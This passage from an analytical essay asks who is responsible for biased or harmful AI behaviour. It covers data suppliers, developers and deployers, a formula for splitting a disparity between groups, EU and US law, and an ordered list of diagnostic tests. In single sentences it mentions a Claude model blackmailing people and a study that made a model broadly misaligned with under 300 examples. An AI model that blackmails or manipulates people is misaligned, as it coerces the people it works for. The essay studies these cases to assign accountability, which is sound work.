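We can narrow the list by asking who could have known about the danger. The writers whose work trained the model could not have foreseen what a hospital would do with the model. The developer knew how it had trained the model, and the hospital knew that it had compressed the model and which patients it would rank. Either could have tested a compressed version. "Could have known" has to include what a reasonable test would have revealed, or companies would benefit from not testing. Deborah Raji was criticizing this sort of negligence when she complained that nobody had checked PULSE on people of color.

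A third approach assigns responsibility to whoever could have prevented the harm with the least effort. Cooper and colleagues favor strict liability for those best placed to prevent harm, because it motivates them to take great care and spares victims losses caused by bad luck. If only one hospital compresses the model, the easiest precaution is probably for that hospital to compare the compressed version with the original. If a thousand hospitals compress it, it takes less work for the developer to test one compressed version and publish it. Responsibility can therefore shift from the hospital to the developer even though the causes of the error stay the same.

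### Data suppliers or model developers?

The case for holding data suppliers responsible is strongest when they know something that nobody else can easily check. For example, the people who assembled a set of medical photos may be the only ones who know that it leaves out clinics in poor areas. Their mistake can also affect every model trained on the photos, so correcting the dataset may prevent more harm than correcting each model.

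But suppliers rarely control what developers do with their data. The hospital algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied used accurate cost records, and it caused harm because its developers treated cost as a measure of illness. Much of a language model's training text also comes from people who never agreed to supply it. Even if Anthropic is right that science fiction encouraged Claude to blackmail people, it would be unreasonable to hold the novelists responsible.

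Model developers choose the data, the objective and the architecture, can test the finished model before release, and usually profit from it. Hooker argues that developers should consider how choices such as how long to train or whether to use differential privacy affect underrepresented groups, and a data supplier could not do that for them.

Developers' best argument is that they can't foresee every use of a general-purpose model. Cooper and colleagues reply that if a developer did not make clear what a model was suitable for, it could share the blame for misuse.

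It seems fairest for data suppliers to answer for whether they describe their data honestly, and for developers to answer for how a model behaves in the uses they promote or should expect. Deployers, the organizations that put a model to use, should answer for their own modifications and decisions. A developer can't pass all of its responsibility to a supplier, because testing the model will often reveal a problem regardless of its cause.

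### Can a disparity be divided completely?

*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) argues that algorithms can make discrimination easier to prove, because an investigator can rerun an algorithm with different inputs but can't rerun a manager's decision that way. For systems that score people for a purpose such as hiring, the paper claims that the difference between two groups' average scores divides completely into structural disadvantage and three effects of the system's design.

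For any quantity v, let D(v) be its average in the advantaged group minus its average in the disadvantaged group. Let f be applicants' true productivity and g the outcome that the designer chose to predict, such as managers' ratings. The model sees only some facts about each applicant, which r stands for. The ideal prediction from those facts is h∘r, and the trained model's actual score is t∘r. Then

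D(t∘r) = D(f) + [D(g) − D(f)] + [D(h∘r) − D(g)] + [D(t∘r) − D(h∘r)]

An invented example shows how it works.

| Quantity | Gap between groups | Change from the row above | What the change measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| True productivity, f | 5 | | |
| Managers' ratings, g | 10 | +5 | Choice of outcome |
| Ideal prediction from the inputs, h∘r | 7 | −3 | Choice of inputs |
| Trained model's score, t∘r | 9 | +2 | Training procedure |

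The first row is the structural disadvantage, a gap that exists before anyone builds a model. Adding the three changes to it gives the gap in the model's scores, 5 + 5 − 3 + 2 = 9.

The parts always add up, because every quantity between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once. The sum would still be correct with different quantities in the middle, so it does not prove that the list of causes is complete.

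The size of each part also depends on the order of the steps. Suppose the inputs are so uninformative that everyone gets the same score, so the final gap is zero. In Kleinberg and colleagues' order, choosing managers' ratings adds 5 points and the poor inputs remove 10. But if we start with the inputs, even the best prediction of *true* productivity from them has no gap, so the inputs remove 5 points and the choice of outcome adds nothing. Lewontin raised the same difficulty with interacting causes.

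Most of the dispute between LeCun and his critics falls under the last part, the training procedure, which includes the sample of training examples, the loss function, the architecture and the settings. If a firm compresses the model afterward, the formula needs another term.

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that an auditor could detect a poor training procedure by training another model from the same starting point and checking whether the new model is much more accurate. This test could miss a lot, because settings that give high average accuracy can still be bad for a small group, as they were on the celebrity photos.

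The formula also covers only differences in average scores. If a model scores one group perfectly but shuffles the scores of an equally productive group at random among its members, all four parts are zero, even though the model is useless for the second group.

The formula can count a gap as structural even when the firm created it, for example if a hostile workplace makes women less productive there. The firm would also need to know workers' true productivity to calculate the structural part, and if it knew that, it would not need to predict managers' ratings.

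The division is still useful as a checklist, and it shows what records an investigator needs. Kleinberg and colleagues want firms to keep the training data, the chosen outcome, the inputs they considered, the training procedure and the finished model. An investigator could then ask how the gap would change if the firm predicted another outcome, or how the training sample differs from the full pool of applicants. Some systems retrain constantly and may not keep such records. Storing them all would be expensive, but Kleinberg and colleagues note that after the 2008 financial crisis, US law required firms to record every transaction in a $400 trillion market.

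For a language model, the records should also include the reward, the preference data and copies of the model saved between training stages. Researchers could trace OLMo 2's harmful answers because Ai2 had published both its data and the saved copies. Outsiders can't repeat OpenAI's investigation of the goblins.

### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act assigns most duties to the provider, the organization that develops a system or puts it on the market under its own name. The act also covers providers based outside the EU, as shown in the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

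For high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or emergency triage, Article 10 requires providers to examine their data for bias and take steps to detect, prevent and reduce it. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, but not equal accuracy for every group. The act therefore treats bias mainly as a data problem, much as LeCun did. A provider could balance its data and still release a network whose design widened the accuracy gap between groups. The act's general duty to manage risks to fundamental rights should cover that case.

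Providers do not have to meet these requirements yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that entered into force on July 27, 2026, postponed them, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) now lists the dates as December 2, 2027, for uses such as hiring and August 2, 2028, for AI built into regulated products. The requirements were delayed partly because the technical standards were late.

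The amendment, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), recognizes that deployers can cause bias too. It allows both deployers and providers of systems that are not high-risk to process sensitive data such as ethnicity when strictly necessary to find and correct bias. This partly answers Hooker's point that developers often lack the labels they need.

It also adds a ban that applies whichever component is at fault. Since December 2, 2026, providers may not market a system that foreseeably and reproducibly generates sexual images of real people without their consent, unless the system has reasonable safeguards. The suggested safeguards include cleaning the data, training the model to refuse, and filtering prompts and outputs. Providers can choose among them as long as the combination works.

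The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Guidelines that the Commission published in July 2025 treat a company that modifies such a model as its new provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Its duties then cover only the modification. However, computation is a poor guide to how much a modification changes behavior. Paulo and colleagues made a model broadly misaligned with fewer than 300 examples, which would require far less computation than the threshold. The hospital's compression would also fall below the threshold, but the hospital would probably count as the provider of its triage system under the act's separate rules for high-risk systems.

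Compensation comes under another law, the European Parliament and Council's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024). It covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after December 8, 2026, counts software as a product, and makes manufacturers strictly liable for defects. The victim still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. But if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove the defect or the link, and the victim shows that it is likely, the court must presume it unless the company proves otherwise. Companies can't avoid liability through their terms of service.

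If several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can recover the full amount from any one of them, and that company can then seek a contribution from the others. This rule suits behaviors with several necessary causes because the victim does not need to work out each company's share of the responsibility.

The cause still matters to the companies. The maker of a defective component is not liable if it proves that the design of the larger product caused the defect. A pretrained model built into an app probably counts as a component, but it is less clear whether a training dataset does, since the finished model doesn't contain it in the ordinary sense. A manufacturer can also avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time. Several studies have now reported bias after compression, so a company that compresses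 models would find it hard to prove that such bias was undiscoverable.

In the triage example, the hospital might count as a manufacturer if rounding the weights was a "substantial modification". The term generally means a change that the original maker's risk assessment did not foresee and that makes the product more dangerous. DataGuidance, a legal information service, explains that a software update or an AI system's continued learning can also count. The original developer might not be liable if it had released the model free of charge and outside any commercial activity.

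The directive covers death, injury, property damage and the loss of personal data. It does not cover a lost job or loan, so it will not help most people whom a biased model treats unfairly. In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive that would have made it easier to prove fault in cases such as discrimination in hiring, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025.

*Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that members of the European Parliament argued in October 2026 over whether to bring the rules back. Socialists and Greens want AI companies to be liable like other manufacturers, while the center-right member Arba Kokalari said the AI Act is enough. But the AI Act mainly regulates how companies build and sell AI systems, and does not itself give victims a general right to compensation.

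Harm during testing is another gap. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) notes that recent incidents with AI agents raised the question of who is responsible before a system reaches the market. Under the new directive, a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it never placed the product on the market or put it into service. Green MEP Kim van Sparrentak wants a new law to cover testing and development.

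### Less discriminatory alternatives in the United States

American law distinguishes between disparate treatment, such as rejecting applicants because they are women, and disparate impact, in which a neutral rule disadvantages one group. An employer can defend such a rule by showing that the business needs it. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, a worker can still win by identifying an alternative that meets the same need with less disparity and that the employer refuses to adopt.

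This makes the choice among equally accurate models a legal matter. Kleinberg and colleagues simulated college admissions with several models, holding the academic standard fixed so that 14% of the students each model admitted went on to earn low grades. Black students made up 7% of the admitted class when the model ignored race, 11% when the researchers first adjusted the inputs to have the same average for both races, and 19% when the model could use race directly.

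A court can compare such alternatives without deciding whether data or architecture caused the original gap. An alternative could use other inputs, another loss function or just another training run. But it must also be lawful, and in 2023 the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious college admissions. The worker also has to find the alternative, which is difficult without the employer's data and model. Even then, the court must decide how much accuracy an employer should give up. Kleinberg and colleagues ask whether a 1% gain in productivity would justify hiring 10% fewer minority workers.

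Federal enforcement has become much weaker. In April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority, and in December 2025 the Justice Department repealed its disparate-impact rules for organizations that receive federal money. Neither step changed Title VII, so workers can still sue their employers.

### Comparing the fixes

The people best able to fix a behavior are not always the ones who caused it, because each fix requires different access.

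| What to change | Who can do it | Access needed | Main cost | A case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | The developer, or anyone who fine-tunes the model | Training data and the means to retrain | Finding or collecting examples, then retraining | Removing 8% of OLMo 2's preference pairs cut harmful answers by 63% |
| Objective | The developer, or anyone who fine-tunes the model | Training code and data, sometimes with group labels | Retraining, and possibly less learning of what the developer wants | A KL penalty cut general misalignment by over 90%, but kept a model from learning altered arithmetic |
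| Architecture | The developer | Everything used in training | Training many candidates from scratch | A search over 729 designs cut a face-recognition disparity only from 0.27 to 0.23 |
| Compression | Anyone who has the original weights | The weights, and sometimes sample text | More memory | Storing Phi-3.5-mini with 4 bits instead of 3 cut newly biased questions from 21.1% to 3.4% |
| Instruction at use | Anyone who controls the prompt | None to the weights or data | Very little, but every prompt must include it | OpenAI told Codex not to mention goblins, which left GPT-5.5's weights unchanged |

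A company that can access a model only over the internet can change the instructions, filter the answers or switch to another model. The company can't reasonably be expected to repair the training, but it can report the problem to the developer and stop using the model for that task.

Instructions are the quickest fix and probably the least reliable, since Dubiński and colleagues found that a small change to a prompt can greatly alter a model's behavior. Changes to the data or the objective last longer because they alter the model itself, but they too can fail on questions the developer did not test.

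The best fix doesn't have to match the cause. In one case, extra photos narrowed a gap that came partly from shared training. A developer should choose a fix based on its results and side effects, then test the repaired model on new cases.

### An order of tests

Finding the responsible component takes a series of tests. It makes sense to start with tests that require no training, and to examine the last steps in building the model before the earlier ones.

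1. Choose the measure, the groups and a version of the model to compare with. Repeat the measurement often enough to see how much it varies by chance.
2. Compare the labels or the reward with an independent measure of what the developer wanted, as Obermeyer and colleagues did with medical records.
3. Remove the instructions given at use, then vary the wording and format of the prompts.
4. If the model is compressed, run the original on the same inputs.
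5. Test the copies saved between training stages to find where the behavior first appears. An earlier stage may still have made it possible.
6. Change the data of that stage and retrain. Attribution scores can suggest which examples to remove, but the comparison should be with a model that lost the same number of random examples.
7. Restore the data and change the objective.
8. Restore the objective and change the architecture or size, with several training runs for each version.
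9. If no single change makes much difference, try changes in pairs, because either of two faults may be enough to produce the behavior.

An outsider who can only send prompts to a model can do little beyond the first and third tests. The other tests require either the model's weights or the records that Kleinberg and colleagues want firms to keep.

A developer who only wants to end the harm can stop testing once one test yields an acceptable fix. A court that has to divide the cost between companies should keep testing, because a successful fix doesn't show that the untested components played no part. The hospital would find its problem at the fourth test and could return to the uncompressed model that day. Only the later tests could show whether the developer's training had left the model so fragile that a little rounding changed its answers.
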